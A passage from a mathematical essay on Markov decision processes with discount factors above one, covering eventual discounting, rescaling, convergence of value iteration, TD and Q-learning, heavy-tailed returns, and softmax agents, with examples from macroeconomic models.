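With finitely many states and actions, this condition is also sufficient. Let w(s) be the largest product of discounts along any path that starts in s, counting the path with no steps as 1. This maximum exists because going around a cycle only lowers the product. A path from s can move to s′ and then follow the best path from there, so w(s) is at least the discount on that step times w(s′). Rescaling with w therefore makes every discount at most one. To get them strictly below one, we can first multiply all the discounts by a number above one that is small enough to keep every cycle's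 product below one, then calculate w from these larger discounts and use it to rescale the original ones.

For the agent that alternates between states A and B, setting w(A) = 1.6 and w(B) = 1 changes the discounts from 1.25 and 0.5 to about 0.78 and 0.8.

On the slippery path, a successful attempt to stay is a cycle with a single step, so its discount remains 1.2 however we rescale. We can change only the discount on a slip, which falls to 0.6 with w = 2 for the high path and 1 for the others. The two results are equally likely, so the average discount is then 0.9. Feinberg and Huang use this kind of rescaling to turn such a process into an ordinary discounted one with different transition probabilities and the same optimal actions. They trace the method to Alan Hoffman. The weighted norms in economic models use the same idea.

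If no action has a random result, an agent can follow any cycle forever. So when the powers of every stationary policy's matrix shrink to zero, as in Pitis's theorem, the product of the discounts around each cycle must be below one. In a finite process without chance, we can therefore always rescale the discounts to below one.

In Pitis's own setting, we can't rescale each state's utilities separately, because comparisons behind the veil of ignorance, between prospects that start in different states, put all utilities on one scale. The coin flip between the careers is such a comparison, because one side starts the person before training and the other after it. With the rescaled utilities, the averages would be (120 + 40)/2 = 80 and (20 + 200)/2 = 110, and the preference would be reversed.

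People sometimes face such a gamble. Suppose a lottery sends half of the applicants to training and lets the other half start work as if they had already graduated. A person who makes plans before the draw may have to choose between the gamble worth 70 and the one worth 60. We could explain a preference for the first with a training discount of 0.625, but only if the discount on the lottery step were twice as large when it led to training as when it led straight to work. In Pitis's theorem, the discount depends only on the state and the action, so it must be the same for both results of the draw. Preferring the first gamble then implies that the training year has a discount above one.

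## Economic models with discounts above one: when planning still converges

Macroeconomists have used discount factors above one to model recessions, because a temporary rise in people's discount factor is a simple way to make them want to save more. In *When Is the Government Spending Multiplier Large?*, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2011) study an unexpected shock of this kind. Stachurski and Zhang report that the discount factor in that study is 1.02 while the shock lasts.

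A household that can save and borrow at a real interest rate r chooses constant consumption when 1 + r = 1/β, where β is its discount factor. If β is 1.02, that rate is about −2%. With stable prices, the central bank would have to set its nominal rate at −2%, but in the model it can't go below zero. People then want to save more than the economy can absorb. The simplest version of the model has no investment, so total saving must be zero, and only a large fall in output can reduce desired saving that far. Prices also fall, and expected further declines raise the real interest rate, which makes people want to save even more.

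Government spending has the opposite effect. In a larger version of the model, spending goes up for 12 quarters while the interest rate stays constant. Output rises by about 1.6 times the extra spending at first and by 2.3 times at the peak.

In each period this shock continues with a probability p, which is at most 0.82 in the cases considered, and otherwise the discount factor drops permanently below one. *Effective Lower Bound Risk* (Hills, Nakata and Schmidt, 2019) studies how the possibility of hitting the bound affects an economy in normal times, so the shocks in its model have to recur. They find that in their main case this risk keeps inflation about a quarter of a percentage point below the central bank's target, because firms that allow for a future slump set lower prices today.

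The discount factor in that model fluctuates around an average of 0.99875. Each period, it closes 15% of the gap to this average and receives a random shock with a standard deviation of about 0.0062. It is therefore above one about 46% of the time.

The discount factor used to value a firm, 1/(1 + r), exceeds one whenever the real interest rate r is negative, even if nobody's patience changes. Sargent and Stachurski cite long historical records in which real rates were negative about a third of the time.

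### What stops working

On the slippery path, a round of value iteration can increase the largest error. If the first guess is 10 too high in every state, the next guess is 12 too high on the high path. The errors still go to zero eventually, but the one-step argument doesn't prove this.

The usual bound on values, r_max/(1−γ), also fails. With a largest reward of 25 and a largest discount of 1.2, it gives −125. Replacing γ with the spectral radius doesn't give a valid bound either. For the agent that alternates between states A and B and earns 1 at every step, the spectral radius is 0.79, so the formula gives a bound of 4.77, but the value of state A is 6.

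Value iteration needs a rule for when to stop. With a fixed discount γ, the remaining error is at most γ/(1−γ) times the last change, or nine times the last change at γ = 0.9. The spectral radius on the slippery path is also 0.9, but the same rule would stop too early there. Suppose the guesses are too high by 0.175 on the high path and by 0.1 on each of the other two. The next update lowers all three by 0.01, so the rule gives an error bound of 0.09, but the guess for the high path is still 0.165 too high.

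The usual bound on the error from cutting off the future also fails when the discount is above one. With a fixed discount γ below one, ignoring everything after n steps changes a value by at most γⁿ × r_max/(1−γ). If γ is 1.2, this expression is negative, so it can't bound the error, and its magnitude grows with n.

### Eventual discounting

Stachurski and Zhang replace the condition γ < 1 with a weaker one called eventual discounting. Let rₙ be the expected product of the next n discounts, from the starting state that makes it largest. Eventual discounting requires rₙ to be below one for some n. The expected product then shrinks to zero, because every further n periods multiply it by at most rₙ.

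Equivalently, eventual discounting holds exactly when the matrix L from the first section has a spectral radius below one. L has one row and one column for each state that drives the discount.

For the shock of 1.02, the matrix's two eigenvalues are the discount factor after the shock and 1.02 × p. At p = 0.82 the second is 0.836, so the condition holds, as it would for any p below 0.98. The same calculation gave 0.6 for the slippery path, where the discount was 1.2 and the chance of staying was even.

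The example also shows why the condition has to cover every starting state. At p = 0.99, a household in the middle of the shock would face an expected product that grows by about 1% per period. A long-run average would not reveal this growth, whatever the value of p, because in the long run this economy is always in its normal state.

If the discount is an independent draw in each period, only its average matters. Suppose the discount is 3 with a probability of 10% and 0.7 otherwise. The average is 0.93, so eventual discounting holds even though some periods triple the weight of the future. It can take a while to show. If today's discount is 3, the expected product over n periods is 3 × 0.93ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below one at n = 17. (Stachurski and Zhang give the product as bⁿ, where b is the average discount. This treats today's discount as unknown, but the condition b < 1 is the same.)

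When high discounts tend to follow high discounts, the average is no longer enough. Take a discount that is 1.1 half of the time and 0.8 the other half, so that it averages 0.95, and vary the chance that it stays the same from one period to the next:

| Chance of staying the same | Spectral radius |
|---|---|
| 0 (strict alternation) | 0.938 |
| 0.5 (independent draws) | 0.950 |
| 0.8 | 0.983 |
| 0.9 | 1.019 |

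The condition fails once the chance reaches 6/7 (about 0.857), because gains compound and long runs of 1.1 are then common enough to outweigh the runs of 0.8.

Economists often let the logarithm of the discount fluctuate around an average μ. If a fraction ρ of each deviation carries over to the next period and the new shocks have standard deviation σ, Stachurski and Zhang calculate a long-run growth factor of

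exp( μ + σ² / (2(1−ρ)²) )

Two of the cases have μ = −0.05, σ = 0.02 and an average discount of about 0.95. The condition holds when ρ = 0.90, where the growth factor is 0.970, but fails when ρ = 0.94, where it is 1.006. A modeller who looked only at average discounts would see almost no difference between the two.

The process in Hills and colleagues' model has a spectral radius of 0.9996, just below the limit of one for convergence. Value iteration takes roughly 1,700 rounds to halve a worst-case error, compared with about 550 if the discount is fixed at its average of 0.99875.

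An asset-pricing model that Albuquerque and colleagues published in 2016 doesn't pass this test. It uses Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate a household's aversion to risk from its willingness to shift consumption over time. Stachurski and Zhang derive a modified condition for these preferences. It raises each discount to a power and multiplies it by the return on assets. With the model's parameters the power is about 3.2, so a discount of 1.01 becomes 1.032. Stachurski and Zhang simulated 100,000 paths and estimated a growth factor of 1.004 per period over 100 periods and 1.013 over 1,000. The household's problem may still have a solution, because nobody had shown the condition to be necessary for Epstein–Zin preferences. But Albuquerque and colleagues had assumed that a solution exists, and derived asset prices from it without solving the problem directly.

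### What the theorem guarantees

Stachurski and Zhang's main theorem covers problems in which the state has two parts. The agent influences one part, such as its wealth, but not the other, which changes over time and determines the discount. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent's choices must satisfy some continuity conditions, which hold automatically when there are finitely many states and actions.

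Under eventual discounting, every policy has a finite value. The Bellman equation has exactly one bounded, continuous solution, which is the value of the best policy. At least one optimal policy exists, and a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it picks an action that maximizes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Value iteration converges to the solution from any bounded, continuous starting guess. Policy iteration, Ronald Howard's method from 1960, also converges to the solution. It calculates a policy's value exactly, switches to any action that looks better, and repeats.

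The theorem therefore recovers nearly everything that a fixed discount below one provides, but it doesn't guarantee that each update reduces the largest error.

Sargent and Stachurski have a short proof that the condition is also necessary when all rewards are positive. Suppose that v = h + Lv has a positive solution v, where h is the list of rewards and L the discount matrix. By a standard theorem on matrices without negative entries, there is a list e of nonnegative weights, not all zero, for which eL = ρe, where ρ is now the spectral radius of L. Taking the weighted sum of both sides gives

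e·v = e·h + ρ(e·v)

Both e·h and e·v are positive, so ρ must be below one.

For a single policy in a finite problem, value iteration converges from every starting guess if and only if the spectral radius of the discounted transition matrix is below one. For some rewards, values are finite even when this condition fails. For example, an agent that stays in one state and receives no reward has a value of zero at any discount, including 1.2. But at a discount of 1.2, value iteration converges only if the first guess is zero. A first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and keeps growing.

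### Contraction after seven updates

The proof of the theorem bounds the difference between two guesses after several updates. If the guesses differ by at most d in every state, then after one update they differ in a given state by at most today's discount times d, because the rewards cancel. After two updates, the difference is at most d times the expected product of two discounts, and after n updates it is at most rₙd. Maximizing over actions doesn't change these bounds, because the actions don't affect the discounts. So if rₙ is below one, a block of n updates is a contraction, even though a single update may not be.

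Banach's theorem then applies to the block, so the block has exactly one fixed point V*. The block is n applications of a single update T, so applying it to TV* gives the same result as applying it to V* and then applying T, which is TV*. TV* is therefore also a fixed point of the block. Since the block has only one, TV* = V*, and V* solves the Bellman equation. Repeating the block converges to V* from any starting point. Starting from each of the first n guesses covers every guess in the sequence, so the whole sequence converges to V*.

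On the slippery path, the agent's actions do affect the discounts, but the same idea works. We start with an error of at most 1 in every state. When the agent tries to stay on the high path, an update turns errors of x on the high path and y on the middle path into an error of at most 0.6x + 0.6y. On the two lower paths, each update reduces the error to at most 0.9 of its previous value.

| Number of updates | Largest error, high path | Largest error, lower paths |
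|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

The error on the high path grows at first because the discount of 1.2 applies immediately, while it takes time for the agent to slip and for the lower discounts to outweigh it. The shortest block that contracts has seven updates.

This proves convergence but gives a poor estimate of its speed. If each block of seven updates leaves 92.9% of the error, we need 63 blocks, or 441 updates, to be sure of reducing an error to 1% of its original size. The exact multiplier after n updates is 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 51 updates.

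### Contraction in one update with weights

The other repair changes how we measure the error. Give the high path a weight of 2 and each of the other paths a weight of 1, and divide the error in each state by its weight before looking for the largest. A weighted error of 1 then allows an error of 2 on the high path and 1 elsewhere. One update has these effects:

- Trying to stay on the high path leaves an error of at most 1.2 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.8, which is 0.9 of the 2 allowed.
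- Jumping from the high path leaves at most 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is 0.45 of the 2 allowed.
- On the middle path, staying leaves at most 0.875 and going down at most 0.9.
- On the low path, at most 0.9 remains.

Every update therefore contracts the weighted error by a factor of 0.9, whatever the agent does, so the standard proof applies again. The weights come from requiring the error on the high path to shrink at the same rate as the rest. If the high path has weight w, then 0.6w + 0.6 = 0.9w, so w = 2. No choice of weights can give a smaller factor, because the spectral radius for the plan of holding on is 0.9. Dividing values by these weights is the same rescaling that earlier brought the average discount on the high path down to 0.9.

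The weights also restore the practical bounds. The largest reward is 25 on the high path and 10 in absolute value elsewhere, so the largest weighted reward is 25/2 = 12.5. No weighted value can exceed 12.5/(1 − 0.9) = 125, so the unweighted values are at most 250 on the high path and 125 on the others. The true values are 182.5 on the high path and 80 and 100 on the others.

The stopping rule bounds the weighted error by nine times the largest weighted change in the last update. If that update changed every value by 0.01, the weighted error is at most 0.09, so the value of the high path is within 0.18 of its true value. This covers the actual error of 0.165, which the ordinary rule's bound did not. Under the weighted bound, we need to look 53 steps ahead to lose less than 1 in value by ignoring later steps, though 51 are enough for the plan of holding on.

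### Keeping a separate error for each state

*Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (Toda, 2021) uses a theorem of Perov's to track errors separately instead of combining them into a single number. The distance between two guesses is a list with one entry for each state that drives the discount, and a matrix B replaces γ. If each update turns a list of distances d into a list no larger than Bd in any entry, and the spectral radius of B is below one, then updating converges to a unique fixed point. The error shrinks at least as fast as βⁿ for any β between the spectral radius and one, where n is the number of updates.

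Toda also generalizes David Blackwell's test, which economists often use to prove that an update is a contraction. The generalized test requires that raising a guess never lowers the result, and that adding a list of constants c to the guess adds at most Bc. For a discount that depends on the current and next exogenous states, the entries of the matrix B are the transition probabilities times the discounts. Toda's proof doesn't require finding a block of updates that contracts, so it is much simpler than the original when there are finitely many exogenous states.

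The list also gives a sharper stopping rule. The remaining errors are at most B(I − B)⁻¹ times the list of last changes. For the plan of holding on, a last change of 0.01 in every state gives an error bound of exactly 0.165 on the high path. If the agent is still choosing among actions, B must cover all of them, most simply by taking the largest entry in each position across the available actions. This matrix gives a bound of 1.8 on the high path, ten times the bound from the weights.

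Toda's matrices also apply when the discount is below one but dividends or wealth grow. An asset's price-dividend ratio is finite if and only if the matrix of probabilities times discounts times dividend growth factors has a spectral radius below one. If the discount is 0.97 and dividends grow by 5% per period, the product is 1.0185 and the ratio is infinite. In a savings problem, the return on wealth plays the same role as dividend growth.

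### When the agent's actions choose the discounts

In Stachurski and Zhang's theorem, all policies share one discount matrix because the discount evolves independently of the agent's actions. They left open the case where it depends on those actions, as it does on the slippery path and in Pitis's framework. Each policy then has its own matrix, and checking only the best policy's matrix isn't enough.

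Suppose an agent can leave with a prize of 70, or wait at a cost of 20 and a discount of 1.2. Waiting always succeeds, so the agent can repeat it as often as it likes. The Bellman equation is

V = max(70, −20 + 1.2V)

Waiting n steps before leaving is worth 100 − 30 × 1.2ⁿ, which gives 70, 64 and 56.8 for n = 0, 1 and 2. The best plan is to leave at once, so the true value is 70. V = 70 solves the equation, since waiting one step would give 64, but V = 100 also solves it, since −20 + 1.2 × 100 = 100. Value iteration ends at 70 if the first guess is below 100, stays at 100 if it starts there, and grows without limit if it starts higher. The option of waiting forever can therefore make value iteration fail, even though the best plan never uses the discount of 1.2.

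Sargent and Stachurski, whose discounts may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, rule this out by requiring a spectral radius below one for every policy. Under this condition, with finitely many states and actions, the Bellman equation again has a unique solution, an optimal policy exists, and value iteration converges. Policy iteration finds an exactly optimal policy in finitely many steps. Pitis's theorem on vanishing powers derives the same condition from preferences, if the plans differ in enough ways.

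Policy iteration converges after one policy change on the slippery path. It starts with the policy of going down at once, which is worth 70, 80 and 100 from the three paths. Trying to stay on the high path for one step would be worth 25 + 0.6 × 70 + 0.6 × 80 = 115, which is more than 70, so the agent switches to trying to stay there. The new policy is worth 182.5 from the high path, and policy iteration stops because no other action now looks better.

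Even a small problem can have too many policies to check one at a time. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are about 10³⁰. We can replace all these checks with a single planning problem. Give the agent a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, and let w(s) be the largest total it can get from state s. If every policy has a spectral radius below one, these totals are finite, because policy iteration only ever raises the total and has finitely many policies to go through. The Bellman equation for this problem implies that, for every action,

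Γ(s,a) · E w(s′) ≤ w(s) − 1

So if we use w as the weights, every action shrinks the weighted error to at most 1 − 1/w_max times its previous size, where w_max is the largest weight. Conversely, if some finite list of positive weights satisfies this inequality, all policies pass.

On the slippery path, the totals are 17.5, 10 and 10, which give a factor of 1 − 1/17.5 = 0.943. This is slightly worse than the 0.9 from the weights 2, 1 and 1, but the method works for any finite problem that meets the condition. The same weights work for every action, so the result also covers an agent that changes its policy at every step.

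Sargent and Stachurski suggest a simpler test that uses a single matrix, with each entry at least as large as the same entry in every policy's matrix. If the spectral radius of this matrix is below one, all policies pass. The slippery path passes this test with a radius of 0.9. But the test can be far too strict. Suppose there are two states, an agent can stay in its current state or move to the other, and every step has a discount of 0.9. Each policy has a spectral radius of 0.9, but a matrix that covers them all needs at least 0.9 in all four entries, so its spectral radius is at least 1.8.

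If the discount doesn't depend on the agent's actions, one small matrix is enough to check whether planning converges. In Sargent and Stachurski's example, a firm orders stock while interest rates vary, and their program stops with an error unless the matrix's spectral radius is below one. The check needs only the matrix for the interest rate, however many stock levels and ordering policies there are. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats the discount as a variable with its own equation, so the diagram of the problem shows which other variables affect it. This can help to tell whether the agent's actions do.

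Recent work extends the theory to more general discounting and to more than one agent. *Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space* (2025) proves fixed-point results that rely on ranking guesses as higher or lower, and applies them to nonlinear discounting. Interest rates can be negative in this setting, so discounts can occasionally exceed one. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) studies two opponents who influence a process and can also end it, with rewards that may be unbounded. Its discounts depend only on the state, but it cites work by Yu, Guo and Xia on games without stopping where discounts also depend on actions.

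## Learning from samples on the slippery path: finite averages, infinite variance

Value iteration and policy iteration require the transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know how often it will slip can still estimate the value of holding on by trying the high path many times. The simplest estimate is the average return over complete runs. How quickly that average converges depends on the variance of the returns, which can be infinite even when the value is finite.

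### When the variance is finite

Let G be the return of a run in which the agent holds on and goes down after its first slip, and let U be the average of G. After one attempt, the agent has either slipped, with 80 still to come, or stayed, with a fresh return G′ still to come. Let T be the return we would record if we replaced G′ by its average. T is 25 + ΓU after a success and 25 + 80Γ after a slip. Then

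G − U = (T − U) + Γ(G′ − U) if the agent stayed

G − U = T − U if it slipped

The extra term averages zero whatever happened on the first attempt, so the variances add up. With p as the probability of staying,

Var(G) = Var(T) + Γ²p × Var(G) = Var(T) × [1 + Γ²p + (Γ²p)² + …]

The variance is finite exactly when Γ²p < 1, whereas the mean requires only Γp < 1. If Γ is at most one, then Γ² ≤ Γ, so a finite mean guarantees a finite variance. If Γ is greater than one, the variance condition is stricter. At p = 0.5, for example, the mean is finite for Γ below 2, but the variance is finite only for Γ below √2, about 1.41.

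| Discount | Value U | Γ²p | Standard deviation of T | Standard deviation of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 182.5 | 0.72 | 61.5 | 116 |
| 1.4 | 270 | 0.98 | 133 | 940 |
| 1.5 | 340 | 1.125 | 195 | infinite |
| 1.9 | 2,020 | 1.805 | 1,843 | infinite |

At Pitis's discount of 1.2, the variance is finite, and the average of 1,000 runs has a standard error of 3.7, about 2% of the value.

### Averaging whole runs at a discount of 1.5

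At a discount of 1.5, the equation for holding on is U = 85 + 0.75U, so U = 340. A run with its first slip on attempt n has probability 0.5ⁿ and a return of 130 × 1.5ⁿ − 50. The return is 145 if the first slip is on the first attempt, about 7,450 if it is on the tenth and about 432,000 if it is on the twentieth. Each extra attempt multiplies a run's contribution to the mean return by about 0.75, so the mean is finite. It multiplies the run's contribution to the mean squared return by about 1.125, so that sum diverges and the variance is infinite.

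This is a case of a general theory from Kesten's 1973 paper *Random Difference Equations and Renewal Theory for Products of Random Matrices*, which studies sequences in which each term is a random multiple of the previous one plus a random amount. A discounted return has this form, with the discounts as multipliers and the rewards as added amounts. Kesten showed that even if the multipliers shrink the terms on average, occasional runs of large multipliers give the return a power-law tail. The probability that the return exceeds x falls like x^(−κ), where κ is the positive exponent for which the average of the multiplier raised to the power κ equals one.

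On the slippery path, the multiplier is 1.5 or 0 with equal probability, so κ solves 0.5 × 1.5^κ = 1, which gives κ ≈ 1.71. The return has finite moments only for orders below κ, so its mean (order 1) is finite and its variance (order 2) is infinite.

Kesten's theorem doesn't quite apply, because it excludes multipliers whose logarithms all lie on an evenly spaced grid, and here there is only one nonzero multiplier. *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case* (Kevei, 2016) covers this case, building on earlier work by Grincevičius. The exponent is the same, but the tail probability times x^κ keeps oscillating instead of approaching a constant. On the slippery path it varies by a factor of two, because returns never fall between consecutive values of 130 × 1.5ⁿ − 50.

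Kevei's worked example is the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2ⁿ ducats if a coin first lands heads on toss n and has an infinite mean. Holding on at a discount of exactly 2 is the same game with the payouts scaled and shifted, since the return is 105 × 2ⁿ − 25 with probability 0.5ⁿ.

At 1.5 the mean is finite, so by the law of large numbers the average of many runs still converges to 340, but slowly. The typical error after N runs shrinks like N^(−0.415) instead of the usual N^(−0.5), so reducing it tenfold takes about 257 times as many runs instead of 100.

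The larger practical problem is that the error is hard to see. In 1,000 runs, there is a 38% chance that no run lasts beyond ten attempts. Such samples average 318 instead of the true 340, because they lack the long runs that contribute the other 22. Their standard deviation is about 454, although the true variance is infinite. The usual 95% confidence interval is then 318 ± 28, which barely includes the true value. If the sample average is a little lower, the interval will often exclude it. By contrast, a single run that first slips on attempt 20 adds 432 to the average of 1,000 runs.

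More data doesn't make the confidence interval valid. The usual formula assumes that the sample standard deviation approaches a true value and that the errors follow a bell curve. Here the sample standard deviation keeps growing, and the errors never come to follow a bell curve. Under Kesten's conditions, the errors would approach a stable law, a heavy-tailed counterpart of the bell curve, but the oscillating tail prevents that here.

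### Learning one step at a time

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the run to end. After each attempt it moves its estimate v for the high path a fraction α of the way towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

v ← v + α × (target − v)

Suppose the agent already knows that the middle path is worth 80. At the true value of 340, the target (T in the variance calculation) is 25 + 1.5 × 340 = 535 after a success and 25 + 1.5 × 80 = 145 after a slip. These average 340, and each differs from it by 195. The noise is bounded because the target uses an estimate for everything after the next step.

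However, the noise is bounded only while the estimate stays near the true value. A success multiplies v by 1 + α/2, a slip multiplies it by 1 − α, and each also adds a fixed amount, so this is another of Kesten's recursions. If α stays constant, the average squared multiplier is 1 − 0.5α + 0.625α², which is below one only for α below 0.8. With larger steps the variance is infinite again, and at α = 1 the long-run distribution of the estimate is the same as that of a whole return. With α = 0.1 the estimate eventually fluctuates around 340 with a standard deviation of 93, and with α = 0.01 the standard deviation is 28.

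α has to shrink for the estimates to converge, but setting it to 1/n on the nth update makes convergence slow. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) shows that with this step size and a fixed discount γ, the mean squared error of Q-learning, a relative of TD learning, shrinks no faster than n^(−2(1−γ)). On the slippery path, 0.75 takes the place of γ, so the typical error shrinks like n^(−0.25). Reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many updates, which is far worse than averaging whole runs, despite the bounded noise. A step size of about 4/n brings the error down to roughly 780/√n, but the 4 comes from 1/(1 − 0.75), which an agent can't calculate without knowing its chance of slipping. Smaller discounts can cause slow convergence too. On the low path, where the discount is 0.9 and nothing is random, steps of 1/n reduce the error only like n^(−0.1).

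Many TD programs have a trace parameter λ, which mixes the one-step target (λ = 0) with the whole return (λ = 1). Each further step of the run multiplies the weight by λΓ, so the target has finite variance when (λΓ)²p < 1. At a discount of 1.5, that means λ below about 0.94.

### Which convergence theorems apply

Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, and its target uses the best estimate in the next state:

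target = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) traces convergence proofs for Q-learning and two related methods to a single result, which Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh published in 1994. It says that the estimates converge to the true values with probability one if

- there are finitely many states and actions;
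- the step sizes for each state and action add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum, which requires trying every action in every state infinitely often;
- the expected update shrinks the largest weighted error by a fixed factor below one;
- the variance of the target grows no faster than the square of the error.

The third assumption allows weights, so it doesn't require discounts below one. At a discount of 1.5, give the high path a weight of 5 and the other paths a weight of 1. Trying to stay then leaves an error of at most 1.5 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) = 4.5, which is 0.9 of the 5 allowed, and every other action also leaves at most 0.9 of the error allowed. The fourth assumption holds because the target depends linearly on finitely many estimates. This assumption limits the noise of one step, and the theorem doesn't require the whole return to have finite variance. Q-learning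 therefore converges on the slippery path at any discount below 2, as long as someone keeps returning the agent to the high path, since it can't climb back.

The same argument covers every finite problem in which all stationary policies have a spectral radius below one, because suitable weights then exist. To evaluate a single policy with TD learning, only that policy needs to meet the condition.

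Without the condition, Q-learning can fail even at a discount of one. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) gives an example in which an agent can return to the same state with no reward and a discount of one. A few lucky early transitions can push the estimate for this loop too high. Repeating the loop never corrects the estimate, because each update uses that same estimate as its target, and the agent ends up with the wrong policy. With a discount above one, a loop can make the error grow, as in the earlier example of waiting for a prize of 70.

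### Where White's analysis needs the cap

A table of estimates is impractical when there are millions of states. Linear function approximation describes each state by a few numbers, called features, and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them. All states share the same weights, so correcting one estimate changes others. *TD Convergence* (2023) notes that, even with ordinary discounts, linear TD learning can diverge if the training states don't appear in the proportions in which the policy visits them in the long run.

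*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016), which Bowling and colleagues drew on, extends the convergence theory to discounts that vary by transition. It assumes that discounts lie between zero and one and that the policy sometimes makes a transition with a discount below one. Under these assumptions, Lemma 3 states that the largest eigenvalue of the discounted transition matrix is below one. The proof starts from the undiscounted matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is one, and shows that lowering its entries reduces this eigenvalue. A discount above one raises an entry, so the proof fails. Pitis points out that the theorem on vanishing powers gives the lemma's conclusion "for free", and that this makes the more general setting easier to analyse.

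However, three of White's later steps use the cap again:

- Lemma 4 says that no row of the matrix, adjusted for the trace parameter, sums to more than one. With λ = 0, the row for holding on sums to the discount itself, 1.5.
- Lemma 1 says that an update shrinks the average squared error, with states weighted by how often the agent visits them or by a related measure called emphasis. The proof replaces the square of each row sum by the row sum, which is valid only up to one.
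- Theorem 3 says that the average update of emphatic TD, a variant that uses the emphasis weights, pulls any error in the feature weights back towards zero. It relies on the row sums from Lemma 4.

(For weighting by visits, Lemma 1 needs a little more than White assumes. In a three-state cycle with discounts 1, 1 and 0, an update with λ = 0 can leave the error the same size.)

The proof needs steps like these because an eigenvalue below one isn't enough by itself, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent alternates between states A and B with a reward of 1 at every step, and the discounts are 1.8 on leaving A and 0.4 on leaving B. Their product is 0.72, so the spectral radius is 0.85, and the true values are 10 and 5. Learning converges to these values if each state has its own table entry. If both states instead have the same single feature, they share one estimate w. The average update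 is then proportional to 1 + 0.8w at A and to 1 − 0.6w at B. The mean of the two is 1 + 0.1w, so an estimate that starts at zero grows forever, even though the agent visits both states in the right proportions.

Emphatic TD converges here, to w = 7.5. It gives more weight to states reached through large discounts, so B counts twice as much as A. But it can diverge on other problems. With discounts of 4 and 0.2, true values of 25 and 6, and a feature equal to 2 in state A and 1 in state B, the emphasis weights are 3 and 12.5. The average update is then proportional to 18.5 + 4.5w, so w again diverges. Theorem 3 therefore requires conditions that Pitis's theorem does not guarantee.

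One fix is to learn rescaled values. If we divide the value of A by √20, both discounts in the last example become 0.89, and the values to learn are about 5.6 and 6. White's results then apply unchanged. But finding the right scale requires knowing the discounts and transition probabilities, which a learner may not know.

On the slippery path, rescaling can't change the discount on a successful attempt. Emphatic TD keeps a running total that it multiplies by the discount at every step, so with a discount of 1.5 that total has infinite variance for the same reason the return does.

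In 2019, Pitis left both a rigorous convergence analysis and experiments to future work. A brief literature search found no later proof devoted to learning from samples with discounts above one, and no learning experiment that used such discounts. The closest result is Pitis's 2026 proof that a form of policy iteration converges for partly random agents, but that method plans with known transition probabilities.

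## An agent that chooses partly at random: when its values become infinite

The agents in that proof follow a softmax policy, which gives every action some probability and better actions more. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual. The policy picks a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,b))

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The positive number β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. If two actions are worth 10 and 8, the agent picks the better one 55% of the time at β = 0.1, 88% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 10.

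In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis derives the softmax policy from axioms and then applies it to amplifying actions, which have discounts above one. A perfect maximizer can avoid such an action altogether, but a softmax agent sometimes takes it, however bad it is, and this can make the agent's values infinite.

### The soft Bellman equation

A softmax agent's values satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

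V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β Q(s,a))

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) · E V(s′)

The second line is the same as before. The first replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version that is always a little higher when there is more than one action. For two actions worth 10 each, it gives 10.69 at β = 1. We can also write it as

V(s) = (average of Q(s,a) under the policy) + H/β

where H = −Σ π log π is the entropy of the agent's choice. Entropy is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and largest if all actions are equally likely. The term H/β is the entropy bonus.

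The bonus seems to violate the independence axiom, under which a coin toss between two outcomes worth 10 is worth exactly 10. Pitis responds by applying the axiom only to chance events in the environment. An agent that makes its own choice could have chosen differently, and the bonus is the value of having that option.

Two further requirements fix the size of the bonus. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions must depend only on the difference between their values, and the probability of an action must depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. If there are at least three actions, and better options mean higher probabilities and no lower values, only the softmax policy with the entropy bonus meets both requirements. Pitis calls the second requirement a strong assumption and concedes that the axioms don't explain why having a choice is valuable.

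If all discounts are bounded by a constant less than one, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution for every β. The smooth maximum never changes by more than the largest change in the Q-values, so multiplying by the discount makes each update a contraction. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for a fixed discount, and Pitis proves it for discounts that vary. The argument fails with amplifying actions because their discounts exceed one.

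### A threshold for β

Pitis states in Proposition 4.1 that in some Markov decision processes, the best deterministic policy has a finite value but the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution when β is low enough.

The proof is an example with one state and two actions, both of which return to that state. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, and the risky one a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. Always playing safe is worth 20. Taking the risk once and then playing safe is worth −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, so a perfect maximizer never does it. The soft Bellman equation is

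V = (1/β) · log[ exp(β(10 + 0.5V)) + exp(β(−25 + 2V)) ]

Pitis shows that the equation has a solution only if β is at least β₀ = (1/5) · log(27/4), about 0.382. Below β₀, the right-hand side is larger than V for every V, so value iteration increases V without bound.

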